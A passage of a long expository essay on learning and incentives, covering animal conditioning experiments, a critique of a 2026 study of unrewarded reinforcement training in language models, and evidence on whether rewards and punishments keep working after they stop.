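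These experiments don't prove that rats plan step by step. A learner could instead store how often each later situation follows the present one (a successor representation) and multiply those frequencies by the current rewards. It would react at once to new food or a spoiled pellet, as the rats did, but not to a newly blocked corridor.

The learned model and the reward both help explain the behaviour. Suppose two equally hungry rats reach a junction, and one has learned that food lies to the left and the other that it lies to the right. The difference in their models explains why they turn different ways. If two rats have the same model but one no longer wants the food, the difference in reward explains why only the other runs. So Loosemore was right that the added machinery explains much of the behaviour, but wrong to suggest that reward becomes a minor parameter, since changing its value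 alone can reverse what the animal does.

R in the planning formula is a value that the agent expects, not a number that adjusts the agent afterwards, so an explanation that relies on planning is a claim about present motivation. To predict what a planner will do in a new place, an observer has to know what it has learned about that place as well as what it was rewarded for. If the prediction fails, the observer can easily rescue it by inventing a belief for the planner. Adams and Dickinson avoided this problem by changing the value of the food themselves before they tested whether the rats would press the lever.

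### Language models that practise without a grader

In *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for Tolman's effect in language models. They trained six Llama and Qwen models, with about 1 to 8 billion parameters each, on mathematics problems. They also trained two image-reading Qwen models to operate websites, computers and phones by clicking and typing.

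Normally, the model writes several answers to each question, and the algorithm makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Xiong and colleagues added an earlier stage in which answers go unchecked and the algorithm treats them all alike. In mathematics, this unrewarded stage alone raised the models' average scores on six benchmarks by 2.4 to 12.9 percentage points. Models trained in both stages finished 0.4 to 3.1 points above models trained with reward throughout.

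Results on the computer tasks were less consistent. On GUI-Odyssey, a set of phone tasks with many steps, the smaller model got 41.4% of steps right after both stages and 34.8% after rewarded training alone. On ScreenSpot, which tests whether a model can locate where to click, it scored 79.7% after both stages and 79.5% after rewarded training alone. The unrewarded stage by itself lowered several of the larger model's scores.

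The gains in mathematics from adding the unrewarded stage are small enough to doubt. For the model that gained 3.1 points, 2.5 of those points came from three more correct answers on a 30-question test and two more on a 40-question test. Xiong and colleagues also list 500 training steps for each stage, so the two-stage models may have improved only because they trained for longer.

"Unrewarded" is also a doubtful description, because the algorithm multiplies every answer's update by 1, as if each had earned a reward. Using the same multiplier for every answer should have no effect on average, since one answer can become more likely only if others become less likely. But Xiong and colleagues' formula also divides each answer's contribution by its length. At the start of each update, this is equivalent to giving each answer a reward of 1 divided by its length, so the formula as written favours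 short answers.

The paper's proof that the unrewarded stage doesn't make a model worse assumes that the model has already shifted towards better words than the version it started from. At the start the two versions are identical, so the formula for the new policy returns the old one, and the proof does not explain how the improvement begins.

The comparison with Tolman's rats has a more basic problem. A rat learns something about the maze when it turns into a blind alley and finds a wall. A model that writes a wrong answer, with no sign that it is wrong, learns nothing new about mathematics. It may only become more consistent in using what it already knows. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 23.0% to 64.4% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, during the unrewarded stage. Meta, which built the model, had reported about 84% for it with different prompts, so most of that ability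 was probably there from the start. The models' original training on text is a closer parallel to the rats' ten unrewarded days. Like DeepSeek's R1-Zero, the models had learned a good deal of mathematics before anyone rewarded a correct answer.

### Sweet water and bright lights

Adams and Dickinson's rats came to avoid the food they had eaten before they fell ill. A theory in which any cue can be associated with any consequence gives no reason to expect them to avoid the food rather than the room.

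John Garcia came across this while studying low doses of radiation. *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* (Domjan, 2015) recounts that rats drank less in the radiation chamber, where the water came in plastic bottles, than in their home cages, where it came in glass. Garcia suspected that the taste of the water was the reason. In 1966 he and Robert Koelling gave rats sweetened water from a spout that set off a light and a noise at every lick. Afterwards some rats got a foot shock, and others were made ill with lithium or radiation. When the experimenters tested the cues separately, the shocked rats avoided the light and noise much more than the sweet taste, and the rats that had been ill did the reverse.

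The Rescorla-Wagner rule can't produce this reversal. It gives each cue a single salience, so the more salient cue should become the stronger one whether the consequence is illness or shock. The rule also has a learning rate that depends on the consequence, but this rate multiplies both cues' gains equally, so it can't change which cue is stronger.

Garcia (1981) recalled that several journals rejected the paper. His group then repeated the experiment using the size and taste of food pellets as cues and got the same pattern. Critics objected that neither study had control groups. A recent shock might make rats wary of any light or noise, and illness might make them wary of any unfamiliar taste, even if they had not connected the shock or illness with what came before it.

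Domjan and his student Van Miller found that both effects were real but brief. In 1981 they ruled them out with a better design. Each rat had one trial with either a light or a sweet taste, followed by either shock or illness. A day later it received the other punishment, so all these rats had experienced both. They were tested on day 6.

| Cue | If illness followed it | If shock followed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
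| Sweet taste | Almost complete avoidance | No sign of learning |
| Light | No sign of learning | Almost complete avoidance |

Under other conditions, rats can learn to avoid a taste paired with a shock. But an observer who knew only which cues and punishments these rats had met would have wrongly predicted half of the results in this table.

### The pig and the piggy bank

Keller and Marian Breland, former students of Skinner, met a similar problem outside the laboratory. They trained animals for zoos, fairs and television, and had conditioned more than 6,000 animals from 38 species. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms*, Breland and Breland (1961) describe pigs that learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually four or five for each portion of food. The pigs learned quickly, but after some weeks or months they began dropping the coins on the way, pushing them along with their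 snouts and tossing them in the air. Eventually a pig would take about ten minutes to move four coins six feet and not earn enough food for the day, and making it hungrier did not help.

A raccoon that had to put two coins in a box to get food rubbed them together for minutes instead, and did so more and more although this earned it nothing. This differs from extinction, because the food was still available and the rubbing delayed it. Pigs naturally root for food and raccoons rub and wash theirs, so the Brelands called the pattern instinctive drift. They concluded that nobody can predict a species' behaviour without knowing its instincts, evolutionary history and way of life.

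In one case the drift appeared as soon as the setting changed. Chickens had learned to pull a loop that swung a toy bat, and they got food at the other end of their cage if the ball reached the back fence. When the trainers removed the cage to take photographs, the chickens jumped onto the field and chased and pecked the ball. This tendency had not shown up during training because the chickens had never been able to reach the ball.

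Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) thought cases like these resembled Pavlovian conditioning more than learning from consequences. On that reading, the coin regularly comes before food, so the pig begins to treat the coin as food. This explains why the intruding behaviour involved feeding, but the theorist still has to know how pigs feed. The Brelands' evidence is also less rigorous than Garcia's. They picked their examples from many failures and reported no control groups, although the same problem developed in pig after pig.

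A learned model of the world doesn't solve this problem, because a pig that planned well would put the coins in the bank. In 2006 Dayan, Niv and colleagues dealt with it by adding an inborn pull towards cues that predict reward. This pull competes with the learned value of each action.

### Skinner's vocabulary and Chomsky's objection

In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), Skinner applied terms from lever-pressing experiments on animals to human speech. Chomsky accepted that the terms were reasonably clear in those experiments, where a response is a recorded lever press and the reinforcer is a food pellet. Outside the experiments, he argued, psychologists had to define "stimulus" and "response" either broadly or narrowly, and both choices caused problems. If everything an animal can detect is a stimulus and everything it does is a response, psychologists have not shown that behaviour follows laws.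 If the words apply only where a law connects the two, behaviour follows laws by definition, but most of what animals do no longer counts as behaviour.

Chomsky's main example was Skinner's account of what people say about paintings. Skinner held that when someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", subtle properties of the painting control the response. Chomsky pointed out that the person could also have said that it was hanging too low, clashed with the wallpaper or reminded them of a camping trip. Skinner could explain each remark by naming a different property of the painting, but only after hearing the remark.

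Chomsky thought "reinforcement" had become just as loose. In Skinner's book, readers can reinforce a writer centuries later, and people can be reinforced by hearing words that nobody spoke. Chomsky concluded that "X is reinforced by Y" had come to mean only that X wants or likes Y, which makes the explanation circular.

He also cited animal experiments, including one in which monkeys kept telling objects apart correctly when their only reward was a 30-second look out of a window. This is evidence against the theory that rewards work by reducing a drive such as hunger. It is only weak evidence against Skinner's theory, because Skinner defined a reinforcer by its effect, and the view kept the monkeys working.

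Kenneth MacCorquodale, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, made that point in a 1970 reply. He complained that much of Chomsky's review attacked drive reduction, which Skinner did not believe in, as Chomsky had acknowledged in passing. On the painting example, MacCorquodale argued that a stimulus acts together with other conditions, including the audience and the speaker's circumstances. An art teacher's question might make "Dutch" likely, while a decorator's might bring out the remark about the wallpaper. He accepted that Skinner's account of speech was an untested hypothesis, but thought it reasonable because its principles came from the laboratory, and he saw no proof that speech needed different ones.

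His answer about the painting is good but limited. An experimenter could vary the question and count the replies, but people can answer questions they have never heard before, and neither Skinner nor MacCorquodale showed how to predict those answers from a record of past reinforcement. Skinner's categories have been more useful in teaching language to autistic children. A teacher might hand over a toy each time a child asks for it by name, and count how often the child asks. The teacher chooses the reinforcer beforehand and can withhold it, so "reinforcer" means much the same as it did in the lever box.

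## Does behaviour built with incentives last when the incentives stop?

A child who has learned to ask for toys in lessons may not ask for them anywhere else. The parents hope the child will also ask at home and will keep asking after the lessons end. Applied behaviour analysts, who use reinforcement to teach skills and reduce harmful behaviour, call it generalisation when trained behaviour spreads to new people and places, and maintenance when it continues after training ends.

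In 1977 Trevor Stokes and Donald Baer reviewed about 270 studies relevant to generalisation. In roughly half of this literature, researchers trained a behaviour and then simply checked whether it carried over, an approach Stokes and Baer called "train and hope". They argued that trainers should deliberately arrange for behaviour to carry over, and collected the techniques that seemed to achieve this.

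The easiest way to make behaviour last after the incentives stop is to teach behaviour that everyday life will reward anyway. A child who learns to say hello usually gets a hello back, but sorting coloured blocks brings no reward outside the lesson.

Trainers can also use more examples. In 1974 Stokes, Baer and a colleague taught four children with intellectual disabilities, who lived in an institution, to wave at people. When only one person had trained them, the children usually did not wave at the twenty or so other members of staff. After a second person also trained them, they waved at most of the other staff. With a single trainer, the same person had been there for every reward, so a child could have learned that waving was rewarded only with that person.

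For similar reasons, trainers can bring classmates or ordinary worksheets into the lesson, or vary the room and the wording so that the behaviour doesn't depend on either. They can also teach learners to prompt themselves, for instance by keeping a record of their own behaviour. If carry-over still fails, they can repeat the training in each new place, which often works but hardly counts as carry-over.

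Another technique is to make rewards so irregular that the learner can't tell when one is due. In 1973 Kazdin and Polster gave two men in a sheltered workshop tokens for talking to their co-workers. When the tokens stopped, the man who had earned them consistently talked less, while the man who had earned them only some of the time carried on. The study had only two participants, but experimenters have found the same pattern in many animals. This conflicts with the simplest reinforcement theory, in which more rewards should build a stronger habit. The learner's expectations explain it better. If every response used to earn a token, five unrewarded responses in a row are a clear sign that something has changed. But if each response had a one-in-ten chance of earning one, any five in a row would go unrewarded 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so the learner has little reason to stop.

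Practitioners have only partly adopted this advice. *Choosing Wisely*, a post on the blog of the Association for Behavior Analysis International (ABAI), still urges them to plan for generalisation from the outset. *Generalization and Maintenance of Prosocial Skills*, a review of research on teaching social behaviour, found that few researchers trained with enough examples for the skills to generalise. More repeated the teaching after the learner's performance had slipped. That can restore a skill, but if the learner keeps needing more lessons, the skill hasn't lasted without training.

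### Wards and homes that ran on tokens

In a token economy, people earn tokens for specified behaviour and exchange them for goods or privileges. Teodoro Ayllon and Nathan Azrin set one up in the 1960s on a psychiatric ward in Illinois, where patients earned tokens for doing jobs and looking after themselves. When Ayllon and Azrin handed out the tokens regardless of work, the patients almost stopped working. Alan Kazdin and Richard Bootzin reviewed such programmes in 1972 and found that behaviour usually returned to its old level, or close to it, once the tokens stopped.

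Later programmes had more mixed results. In 1977 Gordon Paul and Robert Lentz reported on 84 long-term psychiatric patients divided between a token economy with skills training, a therapeutic community and ordinary hospital care. More than 90% of the token group left hospital and stayed out for a substantial period, against about 70% of the therapeutic community and under half of those in ordinary care. Most of them moved to supervised boarding homes, so the result shows only that they could manage with less structure.

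In 1982 Kathryn Kirigin and colleagues compared group homes for young offenders that used tokens and trained house-parents with other group homes. Fewer of the young people in the token homes got into trouble with the law while they lived there, but the two groups no longer differed significantly in the year after they left. Many probably went back to their families and old friends, where the old behaviour may still have been rewarded.

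A 2000 Cochrane review of token economies for schizophrenia found only three suitable randomised trials, with 110 patients in total, and they did not establish whether the benefits lasted after the programmes ended. Trials in which researchers paid people to exercise or give up smoking are larger and easier to interpret.

### Paying people to go to the gym

Charness and Gneezy (2009), in *Incentives to Exercise*, paid students to use a university gym that was already free to them. In their first experiment, with 120 students in Chicago, one group got $25 for going once in a week. Another group got the same $25 and then $100 more for going eight times in the next four weeks. A control group got nothing for exercise. The gym's card reader recorded everyone's visits. In the seven weeks after payment ended, the eight-visit group averaged 1.24 visits a week, up from 0.60 before the experiment.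 The one-visit group's average rose from 0.70 to 0.76, and the control group's fell from 0.59 to 0.56.

The $125 may have given students more free time by letting them work fewer hours. To address this, a second experiment in San Diego offered all the students the same $175 for attending three health checks, but some also had to visit the gym once and others eight times. Gym attendance still rose the most in the eight-visit group, from 0.52 to 1.46 visits a week over the following 13 weeks, compared with a rise from 0.81 to 1.10 in the control group.

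In both experiments, all of the gain came from students who had been going to the gym less than once a week. Charness and Gneezy saw almost no decline after payment ended and calculated that, at the rate of decline in their second experiment, the benefit would take 120 weeks to disappear. But their data ended with the academic year. Dan Acland and Matthew Levy ran a similar trial with students at Berkeley, and the gain largely vanished after the winter holiday.

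Working adults responded less than students. Royer, Stehr and Sydnor (2012), in *Incentives, Commitments and Habit Formation in Exercise*, studied 1,000 employees at the headquarters of a large American company. For four weeks, the treatment group could earn $10 a visit for up to three visits a week to the company gym, and they got free membership. The share who went at least once a week doubled from about 20%. Royer and colleagues estimated that at least 70% of the increase was new exercise rather than exercise moved from elsewhere. Over the next two months, employees who had been offered only these incentives kept about 17% of the gain in weekly attendance, and after that they did not differ significantly from the control group.

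Royer and colleagues also compared the average number of extra visits in the three trials:

| Trial | Extra visits a week during payment | Extra visits a week afterwards | Share kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charness and Gneezy, students | 1.2 | 0.59 | 49% |
| Acland and Levy, students | 1.2 | 0.26 | 22% |
| Royer and colleagues, employees | 0.56 | 0.11 | 20% |

Payment alone had a small lasting effect that the average for all employees does not show. Among those who had not belonged to the gym before, it raised the share attending in a given week by three or four percentage points, and the difference was still there a year later. For existing members, the long-run effect was zero.

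After the four weeks, Royer and colleagues offered a commitment contract to about half of the treatment group, chosen at random. Employees could stake their own money, which would go to charity if they went more than 14 days without a visit in the next eight weeks. Only 12% accepted, staking $58 on average, yet attendance across everyone who got the offer was 25% higher than in the control group for the rest of the year. In the version of their paper published in 2015, the effect was detectable several years later. Because the offer was random, the difference can't be explained by keener employees choosing the contract. However, the contract was itself an incentive during the eight weeks, so only the later attendance is evidence that the behaviour lasted without one.

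Other gym trials have been less encouraging. Mariana Carrera and colleagues offered new members of a private gym rewards worth $30 or $60 for nine visits in six weeks. The rewards had only a moderate effect at the time and no lasting effect (Case Western Reserve University, 2017). Katherine Milkman and colleagues tested 53 programmes that combined planning, reminders and small payments with various extras. *What Happens When Payments End?* (Winkler-Schor and Brauer, 2024) notes that 24 of these raised attendance during the four weeks of payment, but only four raised it in the four weeks afterwards. Four is not many, because 53 tests at the usual 5% threshold would probably produce one or two apparent successes even if none of the programmes had any lasting effect.

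### Paying people to give up smoking and drugs

Incentives have a more lasting effect on smoking. *Incentives for smoking cessation* (Notley, Gentry and colleagues, 2025) pooled 39 randomised trials with 18,303 people from the general population and from particular groups such as psychiatric patients. Some trials only returned the smokers' own deposits, while others paid up to $1,185. At the last follow-up, between six months and two years after the start, about 108 in every 1,000 people with incentives had stopped smoking, compared with 71 in every 1,000 without, a ratio of 1.52. The ratio was only slightly lower, at 1.46, when the analysis left out seven trials that were still paying people at that point. There was no clear link between the size of the payments and success in quitting. In 13 trials with pregnant smokers, incentives roughly doubled the chance of quitting, and the difference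 remained after the birth.

An older review, *Personal financial incentives for changing habitual health-related behaviors* (Mantzari, Vogt and colleagues, 2015), had less encouraging results. It combined 34 trials on smoking, weight and exercise and found that effects lasted two to three months after payment ended, but no longer. The two reviews' findings are more similar than they look. Mantzari and colleagues grouped trials by the time since the last payment, which left few trials in the later groups, and they acknowledged that they might have missed a real effect. Notley and colleagues had many more trials but counted from the start of each programme, so a trial that paid people for three months and tested them at six would cover only three months without payment.

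Even on the better estimate, incentives produced 37 extra quitters per 1,000 people, and nearly nine in ten of those offered incentives were smoking at the end. One reason the successes last may be that nicotine withdrawal is worst in the first weeks. If a payment gets someone through those weeks, staying off cigarettes becomes easier. Keeping up an exercise programme does not get easier in the same way, since the hundredth visit to the gym takes about as long as the tenth.

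Contingency management, a treatment for drug addiction, rewards patients when a urine test shows that they have not used drugs. Few treatments for stimulant addiction work as well. *Contingency Management for Patients Receiving Medication for Opioid Use Disorder*, a meta-analysis, reports an effect size of 0.70 on abstinence from stimulants and 0.58 on abstinence from illicit opioids. An effect size of 0.70 means that the two groups' averages differ by 0.70 standard deviations, so about three-quarters of the rewarded patients do better than the average patient without rewards.

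*Contingency Management interventions for non-prescribed drug use during treatment for opiate addiction* lists a small trial that began with 14 patients on methadone, a prescribed substitute for heroin. For 12 weeks, drug-free tests earned them either vouchers worth up to $900 in total or doses of methadone to take home. The rewarded patients' longest drug-free spells averaged 8.4 weeks, compared with one week in standard care. Five patients relapsed when the rewards ended, usually within a week.

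Larger pools of trials show better, though modest, results. In 2014 Lois Benishek and colleagues found that programmes with prize draws had an effect size of 0.46 at the end of treatment and 0.33 three months later, but no effect at six months. In 2021 Meredith Ginley and colleagues pooled 23 trials that used objective tests up to a year after treatment. The odds of abstinence were 1.22 times as high after contingency management as after other treatments, but the lower end of the margin of error was 1.01, so the true effect could be close to zero.

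One response is to continue the rewards for longer. *Impact of Continuing Care on Recovery From Substance Use Disorder* describes a trial in which cocaine users on methadone had more drug-free tests between weeks 24 and 36 if their programme lasted 36 weeks instead of 12. Only the 36-week group was still earning rewards in that period, so the result confirms that rewards work while they continue but doesn't show whether the behaviour lasts after they stop. The same review describes another trial that is more relevant to that question, in which 12 weeks of payment for abstinence improved results over an 18-month follow-up, most of all for patients who also had cognitive behavioural therapy.

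### Puzzles and felt-tip pens

In most of these trials, the worst outcome was that behaviour returned to its old level. Some psychologists think rewards can leave people less interested in an activity than they were at the start. They call this the undermining effect, and it concerns intrinsic motivation, which means doing something for its own sake.

Edward Deci tested the idea in 1971 with 24 students and a puzzle made of blocks that fit together into many shapes. Each student came for three sessions. In the second, half of them earned a dollar for every shape they completed. The others were never paid. Partway through each session, the experimenter left the room for eight minutes, and an observer timed how long the student kept working on the puzzle instead of doing something else, such as reading the magazines in the room. The paid students spent an average of 248 seconds on it in the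 first session and 198 in the third, after the pay had stopped. The unpaid students went from 214 seconds to 242. With 12 students in each group, the difference between the two groups' changes fell short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett published a stronger experiment in 1973. They chose 51 nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. Some agreed to draw for a certificate with a gold star and a ribbon. Others got the same certificate as a surprise after drawing, and a third group got none. One to two weeks later, the teachers put the pens out in the classroom, and observers recorded how much of their free time the children spent using them. Children who expected the certificate spent 8.6%, compared with 16.7% for those who got no certificate and 18.1% for those who got it as a surprise.

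Both groups of rewarded children drew and then received a certificate, but only one group had been promised it. If a consequence acts only by strengthening the behaviour before it, the promise should not have mattered. Lepper and colleagues suggested that a child who draws to win a reward comes to see drawing as a way to win rewards. A behaviourist can answer that nobody had shown the certificate to be a reinforcer. That is a fair point about terms, but it means an adult who promises a reward can't assume it will reinforce anything.

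### The dispute over which rewards undermine interest

By the 1990s there were about a hundred such experiments, and in 1994 Judy Cameron and David Pierce combined the results of 96 of them. They concluded that rewards in general do not reduce intrinsic motivation and that praise increases it. They found harm only when people expected a tangible reward simply for doing the task, and they called that effect minimal. They also found no harm in five studies that used the design behaviour analysts prefer, which follows the same people through repeated phases with and without rewards.

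Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan disagreed. In 1999 they published a meta-analysis of 128 experiments and argued that Cameron and Pierce had mixed dull tasks with interesting ones. Nobody can lose an interest they never had, so the dull tasks would hide the effect. On interesting tasks, Deci and colleagues found these effects on what people chose to do once the reward had gone:

| Reward | Effect size |
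| --- | --- |
| Tangible, for taking part | −0.40 |
| Tangible, for finishing the task | −0.36 |
| Tangible, for doing well | −0.28 |
| Praise or other positive feedback | +0.33 |

If results follow a bell curve, an effect of −0.36 puts the average rewarded person below about 64% of unrewarded people. The effect is moderate and does not depend on a single type of reward.

In a new analysis of 145 experiments in 2001, Cameron, Pierce and Katherine Banko accepted the point about dull tasks, reporting that rewards raised later interest in them. On interesting tasks, they found that expected, tangible rewards lowered later interest when they were only loosely tied to performance. The two sides still disagreed about rewards for good performance. Deci and colleagues found that these also did harm, whereas Cameron and colleagues found no harm, or even a benefit, when the reward depended on reaching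 a definite level. Part of the disagreement comes from how they sorted the experiments, because a prize for solving four puzzles can count as a reward for finishing or for doing well.

They also disagreed about measurement. In the 1999 analysis, tangible rewards had an effect of −0.34 on how people spent their free time but only −0.07 on how interesting they said the task was. If rewards destroy interest, people should notice that the task interests them less. Deci and colleagues thought behaviour was the better measure, because people may confuse their pleasure in the reward with pleasure in the task. But what people do during a few minutes alone in a laboratory can also reflect boredom with a puzzle they have just worked hard on for money. The nursery experiment is less open to this objection, since at least a week passed before the observers returned.

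In 2014, Christopher Cerasoli, Jessica Nicklin and Michael Ford analysed 183 studies with more than 200,000 people and found that intrinsic motivation predicted the quality of people's work better than incentives did, while incentives better predicted the quantity. Intrinsic motivation mattered less to performance when the incentive was tied directly to performance. These findings are mostly correlations, and they describe performance while incentives were still in place. They suggest that a researcher who only counts visits or finished puzzles may miss a loss of quality. In the 1973 experiment, the children who drew for a certificate produced more pictures during the rewarded session, but judges rated their pictures lower.

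### Why some effects last

Three accounts of motivation make different predictions about what happens when payment stops. A pure reinforcement account predicts extinction, meaning that the behaviour fades without the reward. A habit account predicts that the behaviour can continue if people have repeated it in the same circumstances until they do it there automatically. Deci and Ryan's self-determination theory predicts that people will persist if they enjoy the activity or have come to value its purpose themselves, which is more likely when they feel that they have a choice, are good at the activity and have ties to others involved.

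| | Reinforcement alone | Habit | Self-determination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After payment ends | Decline, unless something else rewards the behaviour | Persistence after enough repetition | Persistence if people have come to value the activity |
| People who already enjoyed it | Return to their earlier level | Little change | Possible fall below their earlier level |
| A break or new surroundings | Depends on the rewards there | Decline, as the old cues are missing | Little effect on people who value it |

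The gym trials fit the habit account in some respects. Eight visits had a lasting effect while one had almost none, and the Berkeley students lost their gains over a holiday. In a Swedish trial that Winkler-Schor and Brauer describe, four weeks of free public transport raised later use more than two weeks did, and two free weeks with messages about what other people do had no such effect. But repetition isn't always enough. Gneezy, Kajackaite and Meier point out in *Incentive based interventions* that people may attend enthusiastically for as long as someone pays them without forming a habit.

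In a harder test of the habit account, John Beshears and colleagues paid some Google employees only for gym visits within a daily two-hour window the employees had chosen, and paid others for visits at any time. Employees with the fixed window went less often, both during payment and afterwards, although on the habit account a fixed time should build a stronger habit. Even between groups that had exercised equally often while paid, visits fell further among those with the fixed window. Perhaps they had learned to exercise at one time or not at all, while the others had learned to fit a visit in when their plans changed. This result is consistent with Stokes and Baer's advice to vary the details of training.

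The gym experiments provide only weak evidence that payment undermines existing motivation. In Charness and Gneezy's second experiment, regular gym-goers who had to make eight visits later went 0.2 fewer times a week than before, while regulars in the control group went 0.24 more times. But the eight-visit group included only 11 regulars, and in the Chicago experiment regulars' attendance fell by 0.07 visits a week in both groups. A month of payment may also be less likely to weaken a gym member's reasons to exercise, such as health, than a reward is to weaken a child's liking for pens.

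Self-determination theory fits the evidence on conservation payments better. Ecuador's government ran two programmes and unexpectedly suspended the payments in both after five years. One had paid individual landowners to leave forest standing, and clearing returned to its old rate after the payments stopped. The other had paid Indigenous communities, who had helped to design it, to keep livestock off fragile highland. More than two years after the money stopped, under 5% of participating households grazed animals there, against around 20% in communities outside the programme. Participants said the agreement matched their values and they felt bound by it. But many had also taken up other ways of earning a living, which made it harder to return to grazing, and the landowners and communities had not been randomly assigned to the two programmes.

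Some results last without a lasting change in motivation. Farmers in Colombia who had been paid to plant trees still had 8% more trees than other farmers eight years after the programme ended. They had to plant each tree only once, and it went on providing shade and fodder. In a randomised trial in Uganda, by contrast, villagers had to refrain from felling trees year after year, and they resumed clearing when the payments ended after two years. A forecast of what will happen after payments end must therefore consider whether people have to keep repeating the behaviour and what they gain by stopping.

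A method can look more durable than it is when people choose whether to accept it. In one trial that Winkler-Schor and Brauer cite, researchers offered some smokers $800 for quitting and others a contract in which they risked $150 of their own money for a similar total. Of those who accepted the contract, 52% stayed off cigarettes for six months, against 17% of those who accepted the plain reward. But only 14% of smokers offered the contract accepted it, compared with 90% of those offered the reward. For every 100 smokers offered each, the contract therefore produced about 7 quitters and the reward about 15.

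Winkler-Schor and Brauer attribute lasting effects to motivation, habits, social norms and cycles in which early success encourages further effort. With four explanations available, researchers can easily find one that fits a programme after it has succeeded, just as a reinforcement theorist can credit a natural reward such as feeling fitter. To make a prediction instead, researchers would have to measure how rewarding each person found exercise during the payment period, and use this to forecast who would still be going to the gym a year later.

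## Does punishment work where it is not applied?

People who punish a behaviour hope it will stop even when nobody is there to punish it, just as people who pay others to go to the gym hope they will keep going after the payments end. A father who scolds his son for hitting his sister wants the boy to leave her alone when the children are by themselves.

### Slaps and shocks

Thorndike once believed that punishment weakened a habit about as much as reward strengthened it. He gave up this view after experiments in which he told people whether their answers were right or wrong. Church (1963) quotes him as concluding that punishing a connection "weakened it little or not at all", though hearing the word "wrong" is a very mild punishment.

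In 1938, Skinner trained two small groups of rats to press a lever for food and then stopped the food. For the first ten minutes without food, the lever slapped one group's paws at every press. Those rats pressed much less at first but more once the slaps ended. By the end of the second day, the two groups had made about the same total number of presses.

William Estes got a similar result with electric shocks in 1944. Shahan, Sutton and colleagues (2023) recount that rats stopped pressing sooner when they were shocked as well as losing food, but pressed more again when the shocks ended. Many psychologists concluded that punishment merely suppresses behaviour for a while.

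Nathan Azrin and William Holz qualified this conclusion in 1966, finding that punishment works much better when it is intense from the start, follows every response immediately, and leaves the animal another way to get the reward. Solomon (1964) had described how the effect depends on the strength of the shock. Weak shocks may only alert an animal, and somewhat stronger ones suppress a habit that later recovers completely. After still stronger shocks the habit recovers only partly, and the strongest can end it with no sign of recovery.

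Azrin and Holz also suggested a different reading of Estes's result. Estes's rats had first got food without shocks and then shocks without food, so a shock may have become a sign that pressing would not bring food. When the shocks ended, the situation looked more like the one in which pressing had brought food. In Azrin and Holz's own experiment, pigeons got food for pecking only in periods when pecking also brought shocks, and they came to peck more when they were shocked. An animal can evidently use a punishment as information about other conditions, such as whether food is available.

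### Back to the first room

If a punished animal learns about the circumstances of punishment, its behaviour should change when the circumstances do. Mark Bouton, a psychologist at the University of Vermont, has spent decades testing this by moving rats between "rooms", which are sets of lever boxes in different parts of the laboratory. Bouton explains in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* that the sets also differ in how they smell, look and feel. In the simplest design, the rats learn a response in room A, stop making it in room B and return to A for a test. A control group stays in one room throughout.

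Bouton, Todd and colleagues (2011), in *Renewal after the extinction of free operant behavior*, trained rats to press a lever for food pellets in one room, then extinguished the pressing in a second room by withholding the pellets. When the rats went back to the first room, they started pressing again, although the lever still produced nothing, an effect psychologists call renewal. Renewal also occurred in a third room where the rats had never pressed a lever, and in rats that had learned to press and then stopped in one room before moving to another.

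The Rescorla-Wagner rule can explain some of this if the room counts as a cue. Suppose the lever and room A are equally salient, so that each ends training with a strength of 0.5. In room B, the lever alone produces an expectation of 0.5. Unrewarded presses then lower the lever to 0.25 and room B to −0.25, for a total of 0. Back in A, the lever's 0.25 and the room's 0.5 add up to 0.75, so most of the expectation returns. But if training and extinction both take place in A, the lever and the room both fall to 0, and the expectation does not return in any room.

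| Rooms for training, extinction and test | Expectation at test, by the rule | What the rats did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, A | 0.75 | Pressed again |
| A, B, C | 0.25 | Pressed again |
| A, A, B | 0 | Pressed again, though less than rats that returned to A |

The last row is the best evidence that extinction masks the first learning rather than erasing it. If the effect came from a remnant of the habit that extinction had not yet removed, tripling the amount of extinction should have weakened it, but it did not. *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats*, a 2026 study, shows that the response can return in some detail. Its rats had a row of levers, of which only the middle one gave a reward. They spread their presses more widely during extinction, but when they returned to the original room, their presses briefly clustered around the middle again. General excitement would not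 have produced that pattern. Still, renewal shows only that some of the original learning survived, because a rat that presses again may have forgotten part of what it knew.

Punished behaviour returns in the same way. *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment* (Marchant, Campbell and colleagues, 2018) reviews experiments in which rats pressed a lever for alcohol or cocaine in room A. In room B the drug was still available, but some presses also brought a shock, and the rats pressed much less. Back in A, with neither drug nor shock, they pressed more again. Marchant and his colleagues designed this procedure because people usually give up a drug while they can still get it, to avoid the harm it does them.

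Fear of the surroundings matters early on, but the lasting suppression depends on the rats having learned what pressing does. Estes had found that shocks could suppress pressing even when pressing did not cause them, so the shocks might just have made room B frightening. Later experimenters checked by pairing each punished rat with another that got the same shocks at the same moments, whatever it did. Marchant and colleagues report that these unavoidable shocks did not reduce pressing for food or cocaine. In a different experiment, which used two levers, rats at first froze at the sight of either one. After a few sessions they froze less, avoided the lever that brought shocks and pressed the other one more.

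Bouton argues that this lesson stays in room B, while the original habit carries over to other rooms, because animals treat what they learn first as generally true and later, conflicting evidence as an exception that belongs to a particular place. This is often sensible. For example, a person who has eaten happily in a dozen restaurants and then gets food poisoning in one of them will avoid that restaurant but keep eating out.

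### Late parents in Haifa

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) tested a punishment at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late parents. Six of the centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child, a few dollars at most, for parents who came more than ten minutes late. The other four served as a control group. The six centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks.

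Lateness rose to about twice its previous level in the centres with the fine, with no similar rise in the control centres. When the fine ended, lateness stayed at the higher level. By psychologists' definition, the fine was not a punishment, because it made lateness more common.

Gneezy and Rustichini point out that the parents' agreement with the centre had not specified what would happen if they came late. Parents might have worried about losing their child's place until they learned from the fine that lateness would cost only 10 shekels. Alternatively, they may have felt guilty about imposing on a teacher until the fine turned her extra time into something they could buy. Either account explains why lateness did not fall when the fine was removed. Parents would still know that the centre was lenient, or would have no particular reason to feel guilty again. The experiment cannot distinguish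 between these accounts, and it followed the parents for only a few weeks after the fine ended.

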